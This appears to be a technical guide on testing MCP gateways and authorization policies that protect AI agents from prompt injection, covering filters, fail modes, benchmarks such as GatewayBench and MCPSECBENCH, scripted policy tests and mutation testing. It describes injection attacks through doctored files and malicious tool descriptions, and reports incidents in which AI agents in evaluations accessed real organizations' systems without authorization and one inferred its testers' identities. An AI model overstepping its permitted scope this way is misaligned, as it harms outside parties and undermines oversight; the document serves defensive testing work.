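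The team uses the pilot to find broken parsers, impossible tasks and wrong labels, then freezes the protocol, which covers the scenarios, labels, prompts, scoring code, number of runs and rules for excluding a run. In an experiment with live models, Liu chose the attacks on 8 development tasks, then recorded hashes of the protocol, the code and its dependencies before sending the first request on 24 test tasks. The program that runs the tests will not start if a frozen file has changed. This check is better than a promise not to edit anything, because people make small fixes and forget them.

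A frozen protocol can still contain errors. Hagverdiyev found the problem with the restored files only in an audit after the run, then fixed the audit but left the saved run and its scores unchanged. Liu and Lu lost four attempts to infrastructure faults, kept the partial records and reported them. Teams should likewise keep invalid runs and report any retries. If runs crash more often when an attack is under way, retrying until one finishes will favour uneventful runs and make the control look better than it is.

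### Three kinds of repeatability

"We repeated the test and got the same result" can mean three different things.

In identical replay, the team resubmits a recorded call from the same state. With a rule-based policy, any difference in the decision or the effect points to a fault in the control or the environment. Liu ran all the scripted cases twice and compared the responses, the ledgers and the structure of the audit logs, ignoring only timestamps and random identifiers. A separate program reran all 344 live-model sessions that had produced a final state, each from its saved starting point.

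When the model chooses its actions again on each run, the team can expect a similar success rate but not the same result every time. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending a byte-identical request to a hosted model 50 times, asking for a program that described a simulated environment. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 were exactly correct. A team that sent the request only once could have accurately reported either success or failure.

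Reproduction by another team is the most demanding kind, because it can expose mistakes that the original team keeps repeating. Hagverdiyev concedes that one team implemented all the mechanisms and most of the oracles, so rerunning that code would reproduce any bug they share. Another team should at least rebuild the environment from the written protocol, and preferably write its own scorer.

Sharing saved outputs is useful, but less so than sharing an environment that others can rerun. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) stores the reply to every model call, so others can recompute all its numbers without paying for new calls. This lets them check the analysis, but not whether the models would give similar replies today.

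### What hosted models prevent

With a hosted model, the provider runs the model on its own machines, so the tester can't hash the model file to check that it is unchanged. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists what a provider can change, including the model's weights, its default instructions, its safety filters and the software that computes the answers. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same reply, because the number of requests processed together varies with the provider's workload and can change how the hardware rounds numbers.

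The most avoidable problem is the alias, a model name that points to whichever version is current. Zhang and colleagues note that two evaluators who use the same alias on different days may be running different models. They compared two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The rate at which the models declined to respond differed by 28 percentage points across nine communities, but by 50 points in one of them and only 3 in another. Because the difference varies this much, a team cannot correct its old results by adding a constant.

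Sometimes no fixed version of the model is available. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compared batches run at least a day apart on a service that offered no permanent version name. Matching the batches task by task could not correct for a change that affected everything in one period, so the paper treated the affected comparisons with caution. Alternating between the conditions within one session is better, because a change then affects all of them about equally. The team should also log the model identity that the provider returns and send a fixed set of probe prompts before and after the run, which can reveal a large change but cannot rule out a small one.

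These problems affect only rates measured from fresh samples. A recorded tool call can still be used after the provider withdraws the model that made it.

### Keeping the test contained

A test that combines hostile instructions with working tools can harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened in tests run with an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

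Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed in September 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It still believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents.

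The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access open to measure what the models could do in realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the incident an authority failure, meaning that the agents could do more than their task entitled them to. The test environment therefore had the fault that a test of an authorization policy is supposed to find.

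The reset also failed, because rebuilding the sandbox could not remove accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. Agents in later runs found and used this material, so the runs were no longer independent of one another.

AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, since it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise admits to having relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who run cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

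- Run the test in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, keep the access keys outside it, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
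- Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic wrote these rules for tests of hacking ability, and three of them need adjustment here. A policy test blocks actions deliberately, and Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task. The legitimate task should therefore remain possible after a denial, as summarizing report.txt does. The stated limits should cover the network and the systems in the exercise but not the rule under test, because telling the assistant never to delete files would change the behaviour the team wants to measure. A monitor that stops calls before they reach the policy would hide the policy decision, so it should come after the enforcement point. Any run it ends before the policy returns a decision is inconclusive.

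An agent can learn about its testers even when the network is sealed. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite initial countermeasures. Teams should remove real names, machine names and old logs from the snapshot, to protect privacy and because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

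## Testing the gateway

A gateway runs several checks on each request and stops at the first check the request fails. If testers send the doctored report.txt with an expired token, the gateway should reject the token, and the testers learn nothing about the content filter. It is better to test the checks one at a time, in the order the gateway runs them.

*About MCP guardrails*, part of the documentation for the open-source gateway agentgateway, sets out the order in which the gateway handles a request. The gateway validates the caller's token, excludes any tool servers the caller may not use, runs its content filters on the request and checks whether the caller may use the requested tool. It then forwards the request and filters the response on the way back. The tool check is part of the authorization policy, which needs its own tests.

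The table below pairs each group of attacks with legitimate traffic, which testers should send along the same path with the same settings.

| Test group | Traffic the gateway should stop | Legitimate traffic to pair with it | Where to look for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller identity and protocol | Missing, expired and misdirected tokens; malformed messages | Valid tokens from every client in use | The tool server's own record of what arrived |
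| Tool servers | Unknown servers, altered credentials, tools that are not on the list | An approved server, before and after a routine update | The tool server's own record |
| Content and tool descriptions | The doctored report.txt; a tool description with a planted instruction | A clean report; a report about prompt injection | The text as the model received it |
| Filter failure | The same attacks while the filter is slow, broken or unreachable | The same clean traffic, during the fault and after it | All of these records |

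### Caller identity and protocol checks

A gateway can support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and still check very little. The November 2025 version of the specification made authorization optional. The July 2026 security requirements oblige servers to reject tokens meant for another server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds the same kinds of flaw in unrelated projects and attributes them to a specification that leaves most decisions about authentication and input checks to each developer.

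Anyone can run the Model Context Protocol's conformance suite on a gateway, but a high score is weak evidence of security. The protocol's *2484 conformance tests required for final seps* requires tests for new features but exempts security recommendations about hardening an implementation.

The numbered tests in GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* are a better starting point. They require the gateway to accept a valid token, reject requests with an invalid token or no token, and handle a change of token. For report.txt, the team should add one test with a valid token that belongs to the second user and another with a token meant for a different server.

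Testers tend to neglect requests with valid tokens, although real systems often mishandle them. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes requests that lost their authorization header on the way, so the server rejected legitimate callers. It also describes servers that validated tokens incorrectly, and others that identified the caller but never checked what that caller was allowed to do. Attack traffic can expose the last two faults but not the first, because a server with that fault still rejects the attacks, as it should.

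Testing a gateway usually means testing it in combination with different clients and login services. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026) is a useful model for this part of the work. Its interoperability test covers clients, gateways, servers that accept the company's own login service, and third-party servers that require their own.

Older security products in front of the gateway can also block legitimate callers. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company that put a web firewall there, with rules against text resembling database attacks. Staff had to tune the firewall to keep it from blocking ordinary MCP traffic and change a list of permitted addresses for every new client vendor. Agents often send code and database queries as arguments, which can trigger such rules, so the legitimate test traffic should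 include some.

### When the gateway checks one thing and forwards another

Some defects appear only when testers compare the request the gateway checked with the request the tool server received. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) explains three such defects, all since fixed in agentgateway.

The first problem arises when a gateway translates a tool call into an ordinary web request. Earlier research on four gateways, including agentgateway and LiteLLM, found that each let a tool's arguments change parts of the request outside their own fields. Testers can detect this by placing a recording server behind the gateway and comparing what arrives with what the tool's schema allows. The paired legitimate case is a file name containing an ampersand or a slash, which must arrive intact.

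The second defect involved large messages. To save memory, agentgateway gave its rules only the first part of an oversized message, without indicating that it was incomplete, and then forwarded the whole message. A rule against forbidden text would therefore work in every test that used short messages but miss any forbidden text after the cutoff in a long one. Testers need to send messages both below and above any size limit.

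In the third case, a client could open a session on a route whose policy denied all traffic and then reuse it on a route that allowed all traffic. The gateway applied the permissive route's policy but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. The flaw received a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Testing each route separately would have missed it, because each policy worked correctly on its own route. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, so testing for session reuse across routes matters only for gateways that still serve older clients. The other two defects do not depend on the MCP version.

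### Admission of tool servers

Each tool server supplies its own list of tools, so some gateways decide in advance which servers to admit and which of their tools to allow. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) tests this kind of control in Enclawed, a product of Metere's company.

Before admitting a server, the gateway checks the server's signed statement of its identity and of the sensitivity of the data it may handle. It verifies the statement against a set of trusted keys that nobody can change after start-up. The operator also lists each server's permitted tools by exact name, and the gateway refuses a call to any other tool before it contacts the server.

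To test the first part, Metere began with valid statements and made one change at a time, such as removing the signature, using an expired key, or raising the sensitivity level after signing. The gateway admitted both valid statements and refused all 12 invalid ones, each at the check designed to catch that change. It matters which check refused each statement, because one early check could have refused all 12 and produced the same score even if the later checks were missing.

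For the second part, a language model wrote 31 evasive variants of tool names. The gateway refused all 31 and admitted only the two exact names on the list. A counter in the simulated network stayed at zero for the refused calls, so the gateway was not returning errors while still sending the requests.

The most useful test result was a weakness in an earlier version of the verifier. That version did not tie a statement to the server that presented it, so a different host could have used a genuine statement. The current verifier enforces a signed list of permitted hosts, but the list is optional. A statement without one is still valid from any host, protected only by the network connection and the choice of trusted keys. An independent team should test that case and ask the owner whether it is acceptable.

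Metere later had a small local model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks in bulk. The gateway refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 distinct forged statements. Metere calls this full coverage, which seems too generous. The gateway compares names exactly, so every wrong name tests the same comparison. The model also had no signing key, so its forgeries could not have reproduced the earlier weakness, which involved a genuine signature in the wrong place. Metere probably learned less from these forgeries than from the twelve well-chosen changes.

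These tests covered only two legitimate statements and two legitimate tool names. Metere also ran a live trial with Google's Gmail server, in which the gateway allowed a permitted tool and refused another. But Google publishes no statement of the kind tested, and for servers like this the product relies on a locally signed extension and can skip the check that the 12 invalid statements exercised. The product also comes in an open edition that only warns when verification fails, so testers have to record which edition they used.

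A server can also change after the gateway has admitted it. Metere leaves this problem to a separate monitoring layer. *MCP-DPT* (2026) surveys several scanners, including MCP-Scan, which examines tool descriptions and pins approved tools before deployment, but a scan can't catch changes made after it runs. Testers can have a mock server rewrite a description after approval and check whether the gateway detects the change. They can pair this test with a legitimate change, in which the server corrects a spelling mistake.

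Finally, testers should know whether the gateway excludes a server or only hides its tools. In agentgateway, the client sees the same thing either way. The gateway never contacts an excluded server, but it connects to a server with hidden tools, fetches its tool list and removes the forbidden entries. If the owner claims that a certain user's sessions never connect to a given server, testers can check this only in that server's own records.

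### Filters for content and tool descriptions

A content filter's miss rate means little unless testers also report its false-alarm rate. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) measured several models used as filters on untampered traffic. One, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, missed only 0.7% of the items it should have blocked in a test of injection screening, but it also blocked 97.3% to 100% of the legitimate items across the tests. Another filter, LAYA-TD, blocked at most 4.4% of the legitimate items but let through 60.7% to 77.1% of the forbidden ones.

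Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because attacks are rare in most traffic. Suppose that one document in a thousand contains a planted instruction and the filter wrongly flags 2% of clean documents. It will raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack it could catch, and the people reviewing them will soon want the filter switched off.

The measured false-positive rate depends largely on which clean texts are chosen. A set of bland reports will make the filter look more accurate than it is. Harder cases include a security handbook that quotes a planted instruction as an example and an email in which a manager really asks someone to delete an old draft. Tool descriptions are also hard, because many legitimately tell the model when to call the tool and what to do first.

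*Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from the software-testing podcast AI in Testing Daily, recommends running the filter in a mode that only logs its verdicts before letting it block anything. The trial should include safe conversations, borderline questions and risky requests spread over several sentences, because context can change a filter's score sharply. The team still has to repeat some of the tests with blocking on, because a log of correct verdicts doesn't prove that the gateway acts on them.

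A filter on a tool's response runs after the tool has executed. If an agent deletes report.txt and the filter blocks the confirmation message, the agent receives an error even though the file has been deleted. Testers who look only at the reply would record a successful block, so they need the ledger of effects here too.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and the code editor Cursor, with 15 runs of each. Attacks on the connection itself always succeeded, and neither of the two filters tested applied to them. Across 11 other types, one filter stopped an average of 17.9% of attacks and the other 28.9%. The second average counts two types that the filter didn't address as zero, and without them it is about 35%.

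The study also separates refusals from execution errors, meaning attacks that failed for technical reasons. On OpenAI's platform without a filter, indirect prompt injection had success and refusal rates of 0%, so by the study's definitions, all 15 runs must have been execution errors. Anyone who read only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the platform had resisted the attack.

Neither rate measures how much legitimate work the filters blocked. Yang and colleagues also think the filters worked partly by making the model more alert to threats, so the results do not isolate the effect of the filtering itself. To measure that effect, a team can pass texts through the gateway without a model and compare the output with the input.

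### GatewayBench

A gateway can also affect security through the list of tools it shows the model. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways on this. Four of them, AgentCore, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX, give the model the full list of tools from every connected server. The other three, Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost, give it a few special tools for finding others on demand.

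The main experiment used 450 tasks in simulated customer management, finance and travel systems. Of these, 150 were legitimate tasks, 150 had an attack in the user's prompt, and 150 had an indirect attack. Among the indirect attacks, 102 came through tools with malicious descriptions and 48 through content that the environment returned. Programs scored the results by checking the environment's final state to see whether the agent had completed the task or reached the attacker's goal.

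Three agent configurations ran these tasks. The base was GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. One variant replaced the model with the stronger GPT-5.4, and the other ran GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

Each task ran with 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 irrelevant tools on the gateway. Their descriptions came from a pool of 11,118 real tools on 251 servers, but a stand-in server answered every call to them with an error. A language model first removed any servers related to the task's subject. Otherwise an agent might have chosen a sensible tool, received an error and failed for a reason unrelated to the gateway.

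With no irrelevant tools, the averages were:

| Agent | Tools shown | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompt attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Full list | 75.3% | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | On demand | 47.5% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Full list | 87.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | On demand | 85.1% | 44.7% | 30.9% |
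| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Full list | 86.7% | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | On demand | 71.8% | 39.8% | 15.6% |

Adding irrelevant tools reduced task completion mainly for the full-list gateways. With GPT-5.4 and 1,500 irrelevant tools, their completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 87.2% to 83.3%, while the rate for the on-demand gateways stayed at about 85%. The full list also grew from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn. In a smaller experiment on tasks with real servers, which covered three gateways and at most 358 irrelevant tools, completion rates mostly stayed steady.

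### Why discovery on demand stopped only some attacks

The GPT-5.4 rows give the fairest comparison because those agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with either design. On-demand discovery cut indirect attacks by about a third and made no difference to attacks in the user's prompt.

Discovering tools on demand changes only which tool descriptions the model reads. If the model is given a full list, it reads a malicious description in every session, even when the task has nothing to do with that tool, whereas with discovery on demand it reads the description only if a search returns the tool. The user's prompt reaches the model whichever gateway is in use, and so does the text of report.txt, because it is returned in response to a legitimate request to read the file.

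The results for the two types of indirect attack fit this explanation. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded between 45.1% and 53.9% of the time on the full-list gateways, depending on the number of irrelevant tools, and about 31% of the time on the other gateways. For attacks through returned content, the averages for the two groups of gateways stayed within about three percentage points of each other.

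Discovery on demand does not guarantee much protection by itself. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded about 20% of the time on Bifrost, 33% on Strata and 41% on Enkrypt, a spread as wide as the gap between the two designs. Bifrost did best partly because it shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, which often cut off the malicious part. This benefit looks accidental, and an attacker who could study the gateway might adapt to it.

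Offering a search tool beside the full list does not help much either. AgentCore does this, and agents used the search tool 11, 19 and 1 times in three configurations of 1,800 runs each.

### Low attack success from an agent that fails at everything

Enkrypt has the best security figures in the base configuration. With GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, 15.3% of prompt attacks and 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded. But the agent completed only 23.3% of the legitimate tasks (35 of 150). It often called tools whose names it had made up instead of following Enkrypt's discovery steps. Attacks that need a tool, such as a fraudulent refund, also fail when the agent can't find that tool.

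Changing the model and keeping the gateway shows what happened:

| Gateway and model (Agents SDK) | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompt attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt, GPT-5.1 | 23.3% | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Enkrypt, GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 38.0% |
| Bifrost, GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Bifrost, GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 45.3% | 21.3% |

Once the model could use the gateway, indirect attacks on Enkrypt succeeded more than three times as often, so most of the apparent protection had come from the agent's inability to use it. Bifrost's attack success rate rose by only six points, which suggests that much of its advantage over the full-list gateways is real. Zheng and colleagues themselves label Enkrypt's low scores a collapse of capability.

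Prompt attacks can serve as a control for this confound. None of these gateways should affect an instruction that the user types, so if prompt attacks succeed less often with a gateway, the agent has probably lost some of its ability to act. The OpenClaw results also need some caution, since fewer prompt attacks succeeded with the on-demand gateways (39.8% against 49.2%) and agents completed fewer legitimate tasks. But lost capability is unlikely to explain the whole gap for attacks through tool descriptions, because that gap is much larger and attacks through returned content again showed no clear difference.

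Teams can account for this by recording, for each run, whether the malicious description reached the model. If the gateway kept it out, the run counts as a block by the gateway. If the agent broke down before it looked for any tool, the run is inconclusive. Dividing the attack rate by the completion rate would be the wrong correction, because the attacks and the legitimate tasks are different tasks and may need different skills.

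Zheng and colleagues ran each condition once, to save time and money, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between runs. For a rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about ±8 percentage points with 150 tasks and ±14 with the 48 attacks through returned content. The results from those 48 attacks therefore can't rule out a modest effect on any single gateway.

The gateways also ran with their default settings, which is reasonable for a comparison but leaves out protections that an operator has to switch on. In June 2026, for example, AWS added optional filters against prompt injection to AgentCore (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). OpenAI has also since released successors to both models. The mechanism should still apply to newer models because it concerns what the model gets to read, but the percentages will probably differ.

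### When a filter times out or fails

Many gateways send text to a separate filtering service, which can be slow or unavailable. The gateway then either refuses the request, which engineers call failing closed, or lets it through unchecked, which they call failing open. Products differ in their defaults:

- agentgateway refuses the request if its outside filter is unreachable or returns an error. An operator can reverse this.
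- MuleSoft, which sells integration software, waits five seconds for the filter by default and then refuses the request. An operator can choose to let such traffic through.
- DefenseClaw, a security tool, lets traffic through by default. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, one setting governs malformed answers and another governs an unreachable service.

A tester who just unplugged DefenseClaw's filtering service would have tested only the second setting. Within one product, one part can block requests when it fails while another lets them through. agentgateway fails closed when its outside filter breaks, but Guan points out that a rule written to deny requests blocks nothing if it fails to evaluate. Since the fix for oversized messages, a message too large to inspect causes such a rule to fail this way. The documentation recommends writing the rule as a condition that requests must meet,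 so that a failure blocks them.

Some traffic also bypasses filters that are working correctly. In agentgateway, the operator lists the kinds of MCP message that each filter should check, and any other kind skips that filter. MuleSoft lets operators check only a sample of messages. These settings are legitimate, but testers should check for them before attributing a missed attack to a filter error.

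A failure test can follow this routine:

1. Send the clean and the doctored report.txt while the filter is working, to confirm that the gateway handles both correctly.
2. Introduce one fault. Make the filter unreachable, delay its answer past the time limit, or have it return an error or a malformed reply.
3. Send both files again, and check what the model received as well as what the gateway logged.
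4. Remove the fault and send the clean file once more, since some systems do not recover by themselves.
5. Restore the environment and repeat with the next fault.

AI in Testing Daily advises causing the failure in the middle of a conversation, when the application has to stop safely and record what happened. If the owner has chosen to fail closed, the refusal of the clean file in step 3 is the expected downside of that choice. Testers should report it separately from the filter's ordinary false alarms. Teams should not assume that a vendor has already done any of this, because GitHub's draft specification includes five timeout tests, all optional.

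Time limits on authorization checks also need testing under load. CNOE's *Phase 0 Research* (2026), from an open-source project that used agentgateway with an outside authorization service, describes a 200-millisecond limit that was too short. When a user asked for the list of tools, the gateway sent a check for every route at once. If the service was busy or had just started, the checks queued and exceeded the limit. The gateway failed closed, and users saw legitimate tools marked as unavailable. The maintainers raised the limit to 10 seconds, about 50 times as long as a normal check takes. A test with one request at a time would have missed the problem. If the gateway had failed open, the same delay would have let requests through unchecked, with no error for users to report.

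## Testing the authorization policy with scripted requests and deliberate faults

Testers should use a script to send prewritten requests to the authorization policy before they test it with a live model.

### Why a script sends the first requests

A model may never make the request that testers need, as happened with GPT in a live-model experiment by Liu. A script makes the request every time, so scripted tests can measure what happens after a harmful request, but not how often a model would make one.

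Scripts can also send requests that a model is unlikely to produce by chance, such as one that reuses an old approval or carries an approval from another user's session. An attacker who controls the agent might send such requests.

The testers have to decide where the script connects. If it sends requests directly to the decision point, it can run thousands of them quickly, but it tests only the decisions. The enforcement point might fail to apply a denial, or the file service might delete a different file from the one the policy checked. It is practical to send every case to the decision point and then send a smaller set, with at least one case per rule, along the agent's own route with the agent's own credentials. For that smaller set, the ledger of effects records what the services did.

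### Changing one element at a time

The easiest starting point is a request that should succeed. Suppose the user has asked the assistant to delete report.txt. The assistant holds a grant to delete that file until 17:00, and the user has approved the deletion once. The script submits this request, which should delete the file. The script then restores the starting state and submits the request again with one thing changed.

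| Element | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The assistant makes the call for the second user, who has no rights to the file | Deny |
| Action | The call overwrites the file | Deny |
| Resource | The call names another of the user's files | Deny |
| Resource | The call names report.txt by a different path | Allow, and the same file disappears |
| Expiry | The call arrives at 17:01 | Deny |
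| Delegation | A colleague makes the call, with a grant from the user and a separate approval | Allow |
| Delegation | The colleague makes the call after the user has withdrawn that grant | Deny |
| Approval | The grant is valid, but nobody has approved the deletion | Hold or deny |
| Approval | The user has approved the deletion, but the grant is missing | Deny |
| Reuse | The assistant submits the same approval a second time | Deny |

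Changing only one thing at a time, as in the gateway tests, lets the tester trace a wrong answer to the check responsible. The cases the policy should allow matter as much as the denials, because a policy that refused everything would still pass eight of these ten rows.

In the reuse case, the file no longer exists after the first deletion, so the second attempt will fail whatever the policy does. The script therefore has to restore the file without resetting the record of used approvals. Liu handles replayed approvals similarly, by recording the authorized first execution and then looking for an additional effect.

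Changing one element at a time keeps the number of requests small. For example, 4 callers, 5 actions, 6 files, 3 grant states (valid, expired, revoked) and 3 approval states (fresh, missing, used) make 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. Testing a base request and every variation that changes one element takes only 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 17 requests. These 17 will miss a fault that requires two conditions at once, such as a rule that skips the expiry check for delegates. Since a policy engine can evaluate all 1,080 combinations almost instantly, the team should run them all if it can label each with the expected decision.

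Labelling each request as one the policy should allow or deny is harder than generating the requests. Some tools generate requests automatically from the existing policy, but Shen (2023) warns in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* that an administrator still has to inspect the answers. The labels should come from the owner's statement of what the task needs. For a narrow claim this is quick, because the owner lists the few combinations that should succeed and all others are labelled as denials.

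Random requests are a poor substitute for either method. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie tried 50 random requests on a policy for running a conference, and none triggered any of its 15 rules. When they used 15 requests built to target the rules, all the rules were triggered.

### Eighteen attacks and 25 legitimate workflows

Liu's main benchmark is a scripted test of this kind, with 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. Ten of the attacks attempt unauthorized reads or writes, for example by using an approval with no grant behind it. Two request a list of tools that the caller should not see, and six abuse the protocol or the state of an approval. The legitimate workflows include near misses, such as a delegated read, an approved delivery and a dry run that should change nothing.

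Five configurations received the same operations with the same notes, grants and destinations, and every case started from a fresh copy of the environment:

- No checks on execution, as a lower bound.
- Connection controls, including an ownership check, header checks and approval prompts, with an operator who approves every prompt.
- The same connection controls, with an operator who declines every high-risk prompt.
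- HCP, Liu's own runtime, which enforces the eight invariants centrally.
- A separate gateway and access list that enforce the same invariants without using HCP's policy code.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks prevented | Inconclusive | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Connection controls, prompts approved | 11 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
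| Connection controls, prompts declined | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and access list | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |

Declining every prompt doubled the number of attacks prevented, from 7 to 14, but it also refused 11 of the 25 legitimate workflows. The attack count alone is misleading, because a configuration that refused everything would score even better on it. Three attacks still succeeded, including both requests for hidden tool lists.

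The replayed-approval case was inconclusive. The script can replay an approval only after the user has approved one legitimate write, and this operator refused that write too. There was no used approval to replay, so Liu did not count the attack as one the configuration had stopped.

With the prompts approved, the connection controls blocked one legitimate workflow, a delegated read, because they checked only who owned the note. Removing the identity check fixed that workflow but let three more attacks through. When Liu let the tool-description scanner block calls instead of only issuing warnings, it stopped two more attacks but broke one more legitimate workflow. Doing the same with the content scanner stopped two more attacks but broke two legitimate workflows.

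The two perfect scores deserve some caution because Liu wrote the invariants, built both systems to satisfy them, and designed the attacks around known properties. The scores are good evidence that both systems implement the invariants, and that a team can do so without a central runtime. They do not estimate what share of real attacks either system would stop, because the 18 attacks were not sampled from those that occur in practice.

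### A permitted read followed by a permitted write

Both systems with perfect scores can still leak data. The invariant on moving data does not stop an assistant from reading a confidential note and pasting it into an ordinary write, if the assistant has permission for both the read and the write.

Liu tested this separately from the 18 attacks, holding the caller, the note and the destination fixed. When the script used the runtime's own transfer mechanism, both systems blocked personal data from going to a destination that did not accept it. When the script read the note in full and passed the text on as an argument, both systems delivered it unless the caller had no grant for the destination.

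The natural response is to make the policy remember what the agent has read. Liu compared two ways of doing so with ordinary per-call rules, using real MCP servers. One is a session budget, under which a sensitive read removes the right to send anything to certain destinations for the rest of the session. The other replaces the text of a sensitive file with a handle, an opaque reference that the agent can pass to a tool but cannot read. The main results were:

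| Scripted workflow | Per-call rules | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file with no grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted outside destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret that the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret that has a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
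| Save a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |

The session budget blocks the leak by refusing later writes without looking at their content, so it also refuses harmless ones. Handles let the harmless writes continue, but they can't protect a secret the agent learned another way. In a related test, they also prevented a user from seeing a classified note the user had legitimately requested. All three approaches failed when the file had the wrong label.

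These results concern whether the policy is adequate, since the written rules allowed every write that leaked data. To test for this problem, a team can put a unique string in a confidential file, have the script read the file and write its contents to each permitted destination, and then search the destinations for the string. The team should then repeat the test, writing an unrelated note instead of the file's contents, because otherwise it won't see whether a session budget also blocks harmless writes. If the owner relies on per-call rules, the claim about the policy must state that it doesn't cover this kind of leak.

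### Planting faults to test the tests

If every scripted case gives the right answer, the policy may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to detect its faults. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, suggest resolving this for penetration tests by deliberately removing some of the protection and checking whether the tests detect the change.

Software engineers call this mutation testing. The team makes many copies of the control and puts one deliberate defect, or seeded fault, into each. A faulty copy is a mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the tests have killed it. The score is then:

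```
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

An equivalent mutant differs from the original policy in its text but behaves identically, so no test can kill it. In one set of real policies, Martin and Xie found two that were exact duplicates. Deleting a rule from one changes nothing, because the other still applies.

A mutation operator is a recipe for making faulty copies. Martin and Xie defined 11 operators for policies in XACML, an older standard language for access rules. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) defines 14 for systems in which agents pass work to one another and each agent has its own list of permitted and forbidden tools. The table groups both sets by the mistake each operator imitates.

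| Mistake | In an access policy | In a multi-agent workflow |
|---|---|---|
| A rule reaches too far | A rule, policy or group of policies applies to every request; a condition is always true | An agent gains a tool that was forbidden to it |
| A rule never applies | A rule, policy or group of policies applies to no request; a condition is always false | A restriction disappears; an agent loses a tool it needs, or the tool becomes forbidden |
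| The answer is reversed | Permit becomes deny, or deny becomes permit | |
| Conflicting rules combine wrongly | A different method resolves conflicts between rules or between policies | |
| A connection is wrong | | A permission points to a different tool; a tool's name changes; a handoff between agents disappears, changes target, reverses or appears where none should exist |
| A part is faulty | | A tool returns errors or garbled data; an agent disappears, loses its instructions or swaps them with another agent |

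The method for combining a policy's rules is easy to overlook because it often takes up one line of the file. In an example by Martin and Xie, the first rule denies certain users, the last rule permits everyone else, and the policy uses the first rule that applies. If someone changes the combining method so that any permission overrides a denial, the last rule permits every request, even though the rules are unchanged.

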